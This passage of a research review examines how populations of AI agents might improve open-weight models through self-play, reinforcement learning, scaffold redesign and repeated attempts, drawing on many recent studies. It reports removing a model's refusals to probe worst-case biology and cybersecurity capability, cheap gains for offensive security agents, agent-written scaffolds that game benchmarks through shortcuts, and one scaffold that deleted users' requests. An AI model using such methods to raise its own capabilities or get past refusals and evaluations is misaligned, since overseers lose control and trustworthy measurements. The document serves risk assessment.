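Programs reached superhuman strength in Go and chess by playing themselves, because a player of those games can win more only by playing better. A task-writer, however, can earn more reward by writing worse tasks, so Wei and colleagues recommend limiting the self-play, keeping the model close to its original instructions and drawing tasks from large amounts of varied real code. They also advise against using self-play to improve ordinary language, because two copies of a model may develop a way of communicating that people don't understand. If they are right, a population could not expect to keep improving its models just by running the same loop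 for longer.

### Repetition and forgetting

Tasks that a model writes for itself tend to become alike. When Wei and colleagues simply asked their model to add bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove large pieces of code gave better results, and adding changes from the project's history gave the best.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found subtler repetition in R-Zero. R-Zero's Challenger loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch, but the check compares only wording and ignores earlier rounds. It can therefore miss that a question about chickens and rabbits needs the same calculation as one about cars and wheels. Li and colleagues kept a record of past questions, translated each question into a short program and penalised the Challenger for questions whose programs were too similar.

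With these changes, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 50.7 in mathematics after three rounds and 52.6 after five. Ordinary R-Zero typically levelled off or got worse after three rounds, drifting back towards the base model's score. Variety prevented this decline, but progress still slowed, from a gain of 8.1 points over the first three rounds to 1.9 over the last two.

The answers can lose variety too. If a model's eight attempts at a task become nearly identical, they will usually all pass or all fail, and GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that performance rose and then collapsed on a fixed set of problems of a single kind, so bad self-written questions can't be the only cause of decline.

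Training on one skill can also damage others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on new data can overwrite weights the model needs for what it learned earlier. The measured losses in these experiments are modest. Zhao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter base model gained 7 points overall but lost 1.9 points on HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, a model trained only to write bugs got worse at fixing them.

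Li and colleagues countered forgetting by taking 30% of each round's training questions from earlier rounds. Agents could more simply keep the old checkpoint and use it for whatever the new one has forgotten, though they would then have to store and run several models.

### Training on unchecked answers

A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can lose the less common parts of what it originally learned, which is called model collapse. Filtering the output helps a great deal. When Huang and colleagues removed R-Zero's rule that between three and seven answers must agree, the average score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7, barely above the base model's 26.3. The mathematics score fell less, from 49.1 to 47.4.

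However, the rule only measures whether the answers agree, so it can't detect a mistake that the Solver makes consistently. If the Solver meets harder questions and its most common answer is wrong more often, it will train on those wrong answers, and nothing inside the loop will reveal the problem. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes research that found that stable self-play requires both control over what enters the training set and a reward with some connection to reality. If either fails, self-play normally collapses.

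Researchers have tried several ways to make self-made labels safer. *Co-rewarding* takes the labels from a second copy of the model that changes more slowly, so a sudden fault in the model being trained does not immediately change the answers it learns from. On mathematics tests, it did 3.31% better on average than other self-rewarding methods, and 7.49% better on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a finished release. In several cases it matched training on correct answers. The survey also describes groups of models that mark each other's work. An agent population could easily do this, but if all its members run the same weights, they will share many mistakes.

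Wang and colleagues instead try to detect when there is nothing left to learn. After each round, they fit a small language model to the questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict. With a perfect fit, this measure would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds (how much they differ) plus the change in their entropy, or variety. In the 15-round run, the measure reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Their method gives new material more weight and stops training when the measure stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

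The measure is flawed because new nonsense is also hard to predict. Even when it works, it mainly helps the agents decide when to stop. A population with saved checkpoints and a reliable held-out test could return to its best version after a collapse, so failed training would waste time and money but not make it permanently weaker. To improve further, it would need something the loop had not already used. Wang and colleagues suggest continuing with outside data, which for a population could mean newly published code, the results of its own work or a stronger model's answers.

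## Whether the original training sets a ceiling on reinforcement learning

The training loops described so far all depend on a model's own successes, and a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. Some researchers conclude that RL only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve sometimes. If they are right, the original training would limit how much a population could improve through practice alone. Testers could estimate that limit in advance by giving the downloaded model a few hundred attempts at each task and counting the tasks it solves at least once.

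### The evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test on models before and after RL in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and one was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. Other groups had trained most of the RL versions, so the results don't depend on one team's methods. Each model got up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem, depending on the benchmark.

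The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model never solved.

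Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it during training. The table shows the percentage of competition mathematics problems it solved, both among those it trained on and among held-out ones.

| Training steps | Trained problems, 1 attempt | Trained problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
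| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps produced most of the improvement on held-out problems. The next 300 steps added 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the held-out ones, and the share of held-out problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods make a model find its existing solutions more often but do not teach it new ways to reason. They also showed that the starting model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. This evidence is weaker, because it comes from only two problems and because an average over all the words in an answer can hide one unlikely step that was essential to the solution.

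Even if the ceiling is real, there is a lot of room below it. After 450 steps, the model solved 28% of held-out problems on the first attempt, while the starting model could solve 69% given 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and all left a gap of more than 40 points between these two measures. If agents closed half of it, the model's first-attempt success rate would rise to almost 49%. A finished release would have a smaller gap left to close.

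### Evidence that RL can add abilities

The best-known counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 experiment by Liu and colleagues. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps, using 16,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The training combined a mixture of reasoning tasks with several measures to keep it stable. The model found solution strategies beyond its starting abilities and rivalled larger models on some tests. The biggest gains generally came on tasks where the starting model had rarely succeeded.

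*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a starker case, in which the starting model never solved certain families of problems in any of its test attempts. Training began with partial credit and later switched to pass or fail, and the model suddenly went from failing the problems to mastering them. Without a suitable reward and mix of tasks, or on easier problems, RL mostly sharpened skills the model already had. The new skills carried over to variations and combinations of the trained problems, but the model still failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

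Partial credit gives the model something to learn from before its first complete success. For example, a program that passes three tests out of ten can earn more than one that passes none. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that some outside structure of this sort is necessary for problems the model never solves. Yue and colleagues would probably agree, since they tested ordinary RL and called for better ways to explore. A population could get past the apparent ceiling this way, but the agents would have to design the partial credit or a sequence of easier tasks themselves.

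Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, got both outcomes from a single training run. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. The trained model usually did better than the starting model with one attempt and worse with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one set of programming competition problems.

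They also compared how the models solved 240 questions, using 16 answers per question from each model. The trained model used fewer strategies, an average of 2.66 per question instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the starting model always compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search, which is much faster. But 16 answers are too few to prove that a strategy is new, because one that the starting model used 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of not appearing.

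### How one mechanism can explain both results

To explain these results, Cheng and colleagues treat an answer as two steps, in which the model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. In simplified form, the probability that the trained model chooses strategy *z* for a new question *x* is proportional to

*p*₀(*z* | *x*) × *w*(*z*, *x*)

Here *p*₀ is the probability before training. The factor *w* combines how much training favoured the strategy on each practice question, giving more weight to questions that resemble *x*. If *p*₀ is zero, the probability after training is also zero, so training of this kind cannot create a strategy.

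Reinforcement learning can make a model use a rare strategy much more often. Suppose a problem has one working strategy and the model picks it once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who allows 100 attempts has a 9.5% chance of seeing a success. If training multiplies the odds of choosing that strategy by 50, the model will pick it about once in 21 attempts, and the tester's chance rises to 99%. The tester would probably report a new ability. If training instead favoured other strategies, the working one could become so rare that the tester would report a lost ability.

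The calculation shows that coverage can widen without new strategies. But Cheng and colleagues assume a fixed stock of strategies, so they have not shown that RL never creates new ones.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses a similar mathematical model to prove that once different tasks need different strategies, any update that improves the average first attempt must make the AI model worse at some task. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RL with a verifier.) The mathematical model is simplified, and the losses may be avoidable in practice. In a study of 3,000 problems, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that ordinary GRPO makes the AI model stop solving problems it originally solved only rarely, because those successes rarely appear in the small groups of attempts used for training. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour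 on these problems preserved the successes.

### Lucky guesses and short runs

Lucky guesses become more likely as the number of attempts grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. If the starting models were guessing like this, they would be able to solve fewer problems than their results suggest.

Yue and colleagues checked for correct guesses by removing the 12 of 30 AIME problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning, then reading the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The starting model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four. On very hard items from an easier school-level test, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The same crossing appeared in programming, where guesses almost never pass a full set of tests.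 Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main result, although so few AIME problems can't show how much it inflates the AIME scores. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by Wen and co-authors, who found that judging the reasoning instead of the final answer can change which model seems to solve a wider range of problems.

Claims of new abilities have a similar weakness. A model that fails all 128 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. A training run makes far more attempts than a test does (about 1.6 million in Cheng and colleagues' run), so it can find and reinforce a success that the testers had no realistic chance of seeing. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so no finite test can completely distinguish creating an ability from finding a very rare one. The practical question for a population of agents is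 whether successes are common enough to find with the computing power it has.

Yue and colleagues may also have stopped training too early, since their run lasted 450 steps and ProRL's lasted 2,000. But their model was losing breadth as training went on, and more of the same training would probably have made this worse. ProRL also used a different mixture of tasks and more safeguards, so it is hard to attribute its results to the extra steps alone. Still, *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theoretical reason to distrust short runs. A model's reward can stay flat for a long time and then rise abruptly, so a model whose run ends during the flat period would seem to have reached its limit.

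### Contaminated models and random rewards

Many of these experiments used Qwen models, and some Qwen models improve even when the rewards are meaningless. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse, and Qwen's improvement largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

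One explanation for Qwen's gains from random rewards is that it had seen the test questions during its original training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) adds that Alibaba's own technical report acknowledged possible contamination. A second explanation is that the limit on the size of each update happened to favour Qwen's habit of reasoning in computer code. Other researchers think this effect is too small to explain the gains and point to the model's general strength, because they have also seen gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

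*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tests whether the wording of the prompt also contributes to the improvement. The researchers used random rewards to train models on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The two kinds of prompt produced sharply different results, although neither contained a real problem. An instruction can bring out useful behaviour, which random updates sometimes reinforce.

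Contamination could mislead both sides of the dispute. A starting model that has partly memorized the answers will eventually produce them, which makes its abilities before RL look broader than they are. RL may then make it recall the answers more reliably, which looks like better reasoning. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing with Llama and on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, so their conclusion doesn't depend on old mathematics tests alone. The exact height of the ceiling on tests like MATH-500 is much less certain. Several of the self-play experiments also used Qwen models and older mathematics tests. A comparison run with random rewards would show how much of their improvement came from the self-written tasks.

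### The curve that flattens

Khatri and colleagues asked how a model's score changes as a training run uses more computing. They found that this curve fitted well:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid / *C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of attempts that succeed after the run has used an amount of computing *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the upper limit that *R* approaches. *C*mid is the computing needed to reach half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply *R* climbs. Together, *B* and *C*mid describe the efficiency of the training.

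In an invented example, a model starts at 20% and has an upper limit of 60%, with *C*mid at 5,000 GPU-hours and *B* at 2. It reaches 40% after 5,000 GPU-hours, 52% after 10,000, 57.6% after 20,000 and 59.4% after 40,000, so the last doubling of compute adds less than 2 points.

This curve is capped at *A*, which depends on the training method and the data as well as the weights. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a better formula for updating the weights also raised it. Other choices, such as keeping the processors busier or changing how the software averages results, mainly made training more efficient.

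Agents with poor training software could therefore reach a low limit and later raise it by improving that software, without new weights, but they could not expect to do this many times. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best training choices and then reversed them one at a time, the limit barely moved. Llama-4 Scout, a larger model with 16 expert networks, had a much higher limit than an 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. After a release halt, agents could move up only to the largest model already in circulation.

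The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total. In the longest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the score up to 100,000. For Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and predicted up to 45,000. Three repeated runs suggested an error of about 0.02 in the curve's upper limit. The predictions are good, but they extend only two or three times as far as the data used to make them. They are also for scores on new problems from the same collection as the training problems. Most of the work was in mathematics, with an early check on programming, and the study did not test long tasks with tools.

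Cheng and colleagues tried the curve in a harder setting. They fitted it to the first 200 steps of their training runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. In the first 200 steps of these real runs, too, a curve with a limit was often almost indistinguishable from one that rises by the same amount with every doubling of computation and never levels off. After step 200, the run with mathematics alone stayed closer to the unlimited curve, while the run with mathematics and programming flattened. Predictions were also less reliable for programming and planning tests than for mathematics.

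Some of the flattening also comes from the percentage scale. The curve tracks the success rate of single attempts, so it can't show whether RL creates new abilities. A model could reach *A* entirely by becoming more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

### OpenAI's attempt to improve a finished release

Most of these experiments started from base models or lightly trained ones. The closest to a direct test of a finished release comes from OpenAI, which published the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal RL methods to try to make a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an adversary with expert staff, specialist data and a computing budget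 of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first trained away almost all of the model's refusals. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser while answering specialist questions and finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line, a browser and 264 practice challenges from security competitions. They kept the hardest, professional-level challenges for the final test.

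The tuned model's biology scores rose substantially on many tests. Part of the rise came from answering questions it had previously refused, so not all of it is new skill. The tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on one internal test and lower on the others. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, the two models were about level on average. The tuned model was still worse than human experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

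Performance on cybersecurity improved much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, possibly by chance, and stayed below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, and had it choose among several possible next actions. Neither method added more than four points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

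In cybersecurity, OpenAI's own specialists could not bring gpt-oss up to the level of o3, a closed model the company had released four months earlier, in April 2025. Wallace and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extensive RL that gpt-oss had already gone through on a broad range of tasks, including software engineering and general tool use. Removing refusals could not raise its hacking scores because it had never refused those tasks. The browser hardly helped either, since the model ignored it in 74% of cases and found useful information with it in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. A few hundred more security exercises were unlikely to fix these weaknesses, since OpenAI's much broader training had not.

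The test may still underestimate what others could achieve. The training sets were small, the scaffolds were simple, and some scores had margins of error several points wide. OpenAI was also deciding whether to release the model, and a reassuring result helped justify the release. The paper does, however, describe failed attempts in enough detail for outsiders to judge the effort, and few agent populations would have OpenAI's staff, private data and training software.

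No comparable public test of a stronger 2026 model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, appears to exist. UK AISI recommends such tests for open-weight models, since checking only a model's answers misses what people could do by altering its weights. The lack of tests matters because finished releases differ in how much RL they have had. Moonshot still improved Kimi K3 further, and Cheng and colleagues improved Gemma-3-12B-IT, a finished Google release, at mathematics. The gpt-oss result shows that a heavily trained model can have little room left to improve in a particular field, but it doesn't show that this is true of every released model.

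### What could raise the limit

RL with a verifier brings in very little outside information. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, so the 1.6 million attempts in Cheng and colleagues' run delivered at most about 200 kilobytes of information about which answers were right. The model wrote everything else it trained on. Pass-or-fail feedback can be enough to teach a model which of its methods work, but it is a poor way to teach thousands of facts about a field the model has never read about.

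Continued pretraining is a more direct way to add knowledge. Developers or agents resume the original training on new text, so the model learns from every word of a chemistry textbook or software manual rather than only from one score at the end of an attempt, as in RL. If the text teaches a method the model lacked, later RL can reinforce it. But training on raw text can weaken skills the model gained in post-training, so agents that start from a finished release may have to repeat some of that post-training.

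The evidence from gpt-oss on this point is indirect. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining text and roughly halved the amount of some other biology material. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology material OpenAI had not cut in this way. After the same training to stop them refusing requests, the two models did about equally well on biology tests, which suggests that more biology text would bring no quick gains. Even so, Wallace and colleagues say that further pretraining, which they did not try, might have worked better than their RL, because many dangerous tasks depend more on knowledge than on reasoning.

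Agents can also get new data by acting. Yue and colleagues studied models that gave one answer and received one score, and they suggest that repeated interaction with a real environment could produce experience the original training never contained. For example, an agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again receives outside information at every step. A population of agents would collect a lot of this data in its ordinary work. Whether the data raises the limit would depend on how much of it was both correct and new to the model.

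A stronger teacher can supply whole solutions that the student would almost never have found. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its starting model, both with few attempts and with many. RL on the same starting model had not achieved this. But the teacher has to suit the student. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. The smaller Qwen model improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, while Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics.

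## Better scaffolds and more attempts around unchanged weights

Most of gpt-oss's failures in OpenAI's security tests came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly. More training could address these, as could changing the scaffold without changing the weights, for example by adding a clock, better tool instructions or a list of approaches still to try. Agents can also retry failed tasks.

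### What a scaffold can and cannot change

A scaffold determines what the model reads and what happens to the text it writes. A tool for running code lets a model see what a program does instead of guessing. Saved notes carry information from one session to the next, which helps because a model can read only a limited amount of text at a time. The scaffold can also make the model plan before it starts, check its work before it finishes, or pass parts of a job to other copies of itself.

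Small improvements of this kind add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. It completes the job 0.98^50, or 36%, of the time. A check that catches and repairs half the mistakes raises the success rate per step to 99%, and the model completes the job 61% of the time.

But if one of the 50 steps is beyond the model's ability, the job fails every time, however good the checks are. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but the model still has to identify what is missing and interpret the results correctly. Extra copies don't remove this limit, because copies with the same weights mostly lack the same abilities.

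### Paying once or paying every time

A better tool is paid for once and can then be used by every copy of the agent, while repeated attempts cost money on every task. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, call the first kind of spending adaptation-time compute and the second deployment-time compute. The difference matters a great deal to a large population. If 100,000 agents share a $1,000 improvement, each pays one cent. If they all make ten attempts at every job instead of one, the population needs ten times as much computing for as long as it does so.

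The returns on extra attempts also shrink. Earlier research found that pass@k often follows this formula:

pass@k ≈ exp(−*a* × *k*^(−*b*))

Here *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the model and the tasks. Suppose a model solves 58% of tasks on the first attempt and *b* is 0.5. The formula then gives 76% solved within 4 attempts, 87% within 16 and 93% within 64, so successive fourfold increases in attempts add 18, 11 and 6 points. With enough attempts, the formula approaches 100% for any model. This is too high if a test includes tasks the model can never solve, so the formula is safe to use only within the range that researchers have measured.

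### The Princeton study

Wei, Stroebl and four co-authors, most of them at Princeton University, asked how much someone with a small budget could improve an open-weight model at security exercises without help from a stronger model or a human expert. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba published in 2024, and exercises from a competition for high school students. In each exercise, the agent searches for a short piece of hidden text and learns from an automatic check whether it has found the right one. The researchers removed 10 faulty exercises from a set of 100, used 54 for development and kept 36 for the test. With an ordinary scaffold that allowed 20 rounds of interaction, the model's pass@1 on the test was 0.58.

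The researchers then tried five changes and estimated what each would cost on Nvidia H100 processors.

| Change | When the agents pay | Cost, or what 8 GPU-hours buy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | On every task | Up to 33 attempts at each test exercise |
| More rounds per attempt | On every task | No further gain in pass@1 beyond 40 rounds, which cost 2.5 GPU-hours |
| New advice in the prompt after each failure | On every task | Up to 15 attempts at each test exercise |
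| Fine-tuning on the model's own successes | Once | 7.1 GPU-hours, including the final test |
| Redesigning the scaffold's workflow | Once | About 2 GPU-hours per design, plus 1.3 for the final test |

With 8 GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, the success rate rose from 58% to more than 81% of the test exercises, a relative increase of more than 40%. Giving the model new advice after each failure worked best. The same model read the record of its failed attempt and wrote one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the scaffold added this to the prompt for the next attempt. This did better than plain repetition because later attempts could avoid earlier mistakes.

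Most of the gain depends on being able to retry. An agent that works on a copy of a problem on its own machine can fail 14 times, succeed on the 15th attempt and count the problem as solved. A live system may change or react after a failed attempt, so Wei, Stroebl and colleagues counted only pass@1, the success rate with a single attempt, for live systems. That rules out repeated attempts and advice after failures. The agents can still allow more rounds, fine-tune the model or redesign the workflow in advance, but these helped less for the same money. The same limit applies to paid work, since a client wants only one finished job.

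The researchers fine-tuned the model for five passes on only 33 successful records, all from its single run through the development exercises. The new version beat the original on the test exercises at every number of attempts they tried. Since all the examples came from the model itself, the training probably made it use existing skills more reliably. A version trained for ten passes had a higher pass@1 on the development exercises, but its attempts became more alike and it solved fewer exercises when it was given many attempts. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss of variety after reinforcement learning.

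The exercises were easy, and the model could already solve more than half of them in one attempt, so many of the rest were probably within its reach. The test had 36 exercises, so each one is worth almost 3 percentage points. The researchers also used the test results to choose the best setting for each method, which makes the gains look slightly larger than they would on new exercises. But more attempts and more rounds also helped on two harder sets, again with diminishing returns.

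The model's age matters too. It often got stuck and repeated the same command, and the basic scaffold could not shorten a conversation that grew too long. Developers have since trained newer models on long tasks with tools, so agents starting from a 2026 release would have fewer of these faults to fix. For difficult work, the hundreds of attempts per challenge that Wallace and colleagues estimated for gpt-oss are probably a better guide than the $36 figure.

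### How automated scaffold search works

The Princeton researchers redesigned the workflow using Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a method Hu, Lu and Clune introduced in 2024. *SIA* (2026) describes ADAS as a search over combinations of sub-agents, tools and prompts around a fixed model. In the Princeton version, a model receives an archive of earlier designs with their scores. It explains why a new design might work better and writes a program for it. The software tests the program on the development exercises, adds it to the archive with its score, and repeats the process.

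The designer and the agent doing the exercises ran on the same Qwen model, and the search still found a workflow with a higher pass@1 than the original. Progress was uneven. The designer could learn only from each workflow's average success rate, which varied considerably by chance.

The archive keeps the search from getting stuck. According to the survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a search that only edits its latest version often stalls because an early choice limits later changes or a fix for one group of tasks breaks another. With an archive, the search can return to an older version and develop it differently.

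The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) also keeps an archive, and it favours versions with better scores when choosing which to develop next. Its agents can rewrite all of their own code, including the tools they use to edit code. An agent might write itself a more precise editor, which would then help it make the next change, so improvements can in principle build on one another. But a comparison in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) lists it among the systems that use different models to propose the changes and to do the tasks, so this was not a single model improving itself.

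Xu's own experiment is closer to an agent population, because the same model did the tasks and rewrote the scaffold, and one of the four models he tested was the open-weight GLM-5.3. Each model started with a 49-line scaffold that could do little more than run commands. In each of five rounds, it worked through 60 new tasks, read the complete records and rewrote the scaffold. The tasks came from five benchmarks in different fields, including coding, office documents and customer service at a bank. The table shows average scores on held-out tasks from those benchmarks. The engineers' scaffolds are Anthropic's Claude Code for the GLM models and OpenAI's Codex for the GPT models.

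| Model | 49-line scaffold | Engineers' scaffold | Scaffold written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 59.6 | 60.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 54.3 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 54.8 | 37.2 |

GLM-5.3 gained about 5 points, which only matched the result from a scaffold that engineers had already written. If agents can download a good scaffold, they should measure their progress from there, just as they would measure it from a finished release rather than a base model. By that standard, GLM-5.3 gained almost nothing.

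The experiment suggests that an open-weight model can do the engineering work on its own scaffold. Most of the changes were simple. All four models shortened very long outputs, limited how long a command could run and condensed the conversation when it approached the length limit. Three also added a check that the agent had delivered what the task required. Nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. More than half of GLM-5.3's came from tasks it had previously answered wrongly, which is better evidence that a scaffold can help a model solve problems.

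The weaker models had trouble with the same work. GPT-5.6 Luna's scaffold deleted old messages, including the user's requests, to save space. The model then repeatedly inspected its surroundings until time ran out. When it read the records, it attributed these long runs to useless repetition and deleted even more, cutting the retained history from 480,000 characters to 48,000. Xu's process did not compare the new version's score with the old one's. A population could add this comparison and undo bad changes, but it would have to run extra tests. Xu worked alone and repeated the full process only for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose three runs gave very similar averages.

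### Improving only the instructions

Agents can also rewrite only the written guidance that the model reads, without changing the scaffold's code. In *SELFOP* (2026), Ullah, Kaya and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini on a benchmark about known flaws in real software. After each batch of 16 tasks, the same model traced every result back to the agent's mistakes, and each mistake to the guidance that had caused it or failed to prevent it. The method kept only suggested improvements that came up in at least a fifth of the batch, then labelled each one as new or already covered by the guidance. It stopped when hardly any suggestions were new.

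With the new guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 38% to 55%, higher than the 49% GPT-5.4 scored with its original guidance. GPT-5.4 improved to 67.5%. These gains are much larger than the 2 to 3 points by which scores varied when the researchers repeated a test. Most of the new guidance concerned working habits, such as pursuing one hypothesis at a time and not treating a result as proven until it had passed certain checks.

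The method also used published information about each flaw while it worked out what had gone wrong, so the improvement did not come from experience alone. When the method had only success or failure to learn from, the smaller model's score rose from 36% to 45%. Testing alone cost $1,400 for one set of successive versions on 80 tasks, which is modest for a company but would matter to agents paying their own way. Ullah and colleagues tested two closed models on a single benchmark, so an open-weight model might not gain as much.

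### Whether the gains carry over to new tasks

A search that tries many scaffolds on the same tasks can find one that suits those tasks and nothing else. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, separated this effect from real improvement. They split the gain in score, Δ*S*, into three parts:

Δ*S* = *O* + *T* + *G*

They measured *O*, the part due to overfitting, by removing any shortcuts from the new scaffold and seeing how far the score fell. *T* is the gain the old scaffold would get from using as much computing per task as the new one. The remainder, *G*, is an upper limit on general improvement, since some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed. For example, a search raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on real software problems by 27.1 points. About 6 points came from shortcuts and another 6 from extra computing, which left at most 15 points of general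 improvement.

Of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method, 21 showed a statistically significant gain on the tasks used for the search. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%, so about a third came from neither. In one extreme case, the scaffold that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for a model with 0.8 billion parameters got a perfect score on simulated household tasks without calling the model. The scaffold contained lists of where objects usually were and fixed recipes for the tasks.

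Software problems gave better results, with few shortcuts, but the remaining gains still did not reliably carry over to held-out tasks. Two Qwen models appeared to improve by 8.3 and 12.5 points with no detected shortcuts or extra computing, yet both did worse than before on held-out tasks. In most of these experiments, the stronger Claude model wrote scaffolds for small Qwen models. When it worked on its own scaffold, it gained 48.6 points in mathematics, all from overfitting, and nothing on software problems.

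Agents that can attempt a task several times may also do better to use those attempts on the task itself than on searching for a better scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on Terminal-Bench 2.1 using three closed models, with five attempts per task for each method. Without a verifier, choosing the best of five independent attempts raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while scaffold search lowered it to 67.4%. With a verifier, five independent attempts solved 82% of the tasks at least once, revising earlier attempts solved 87%, and scaffold search solved 79%.

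When Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched for a better scaffold on 45 tasks and tested the result on 34 others, the average on those 34 stayed at 63.2%. An improvement there might still have justified the expense of the search, since the scaffold could have been reused on later tasks.

Xu, by contrast, found gains of 12.6 points for GLM-5.3 and 18 for GPT-5.6 Sol on held-out tasks from the same benchmark. The models were newer, and his search used five kinds of tasks, making shortcuts for a single benchmark less useful. His starting scaffold also had obvious faults to repair, such as crashing when a command printed too much text. Each test used only about 30 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, and neither result settles how much a good scaffold can still improve.

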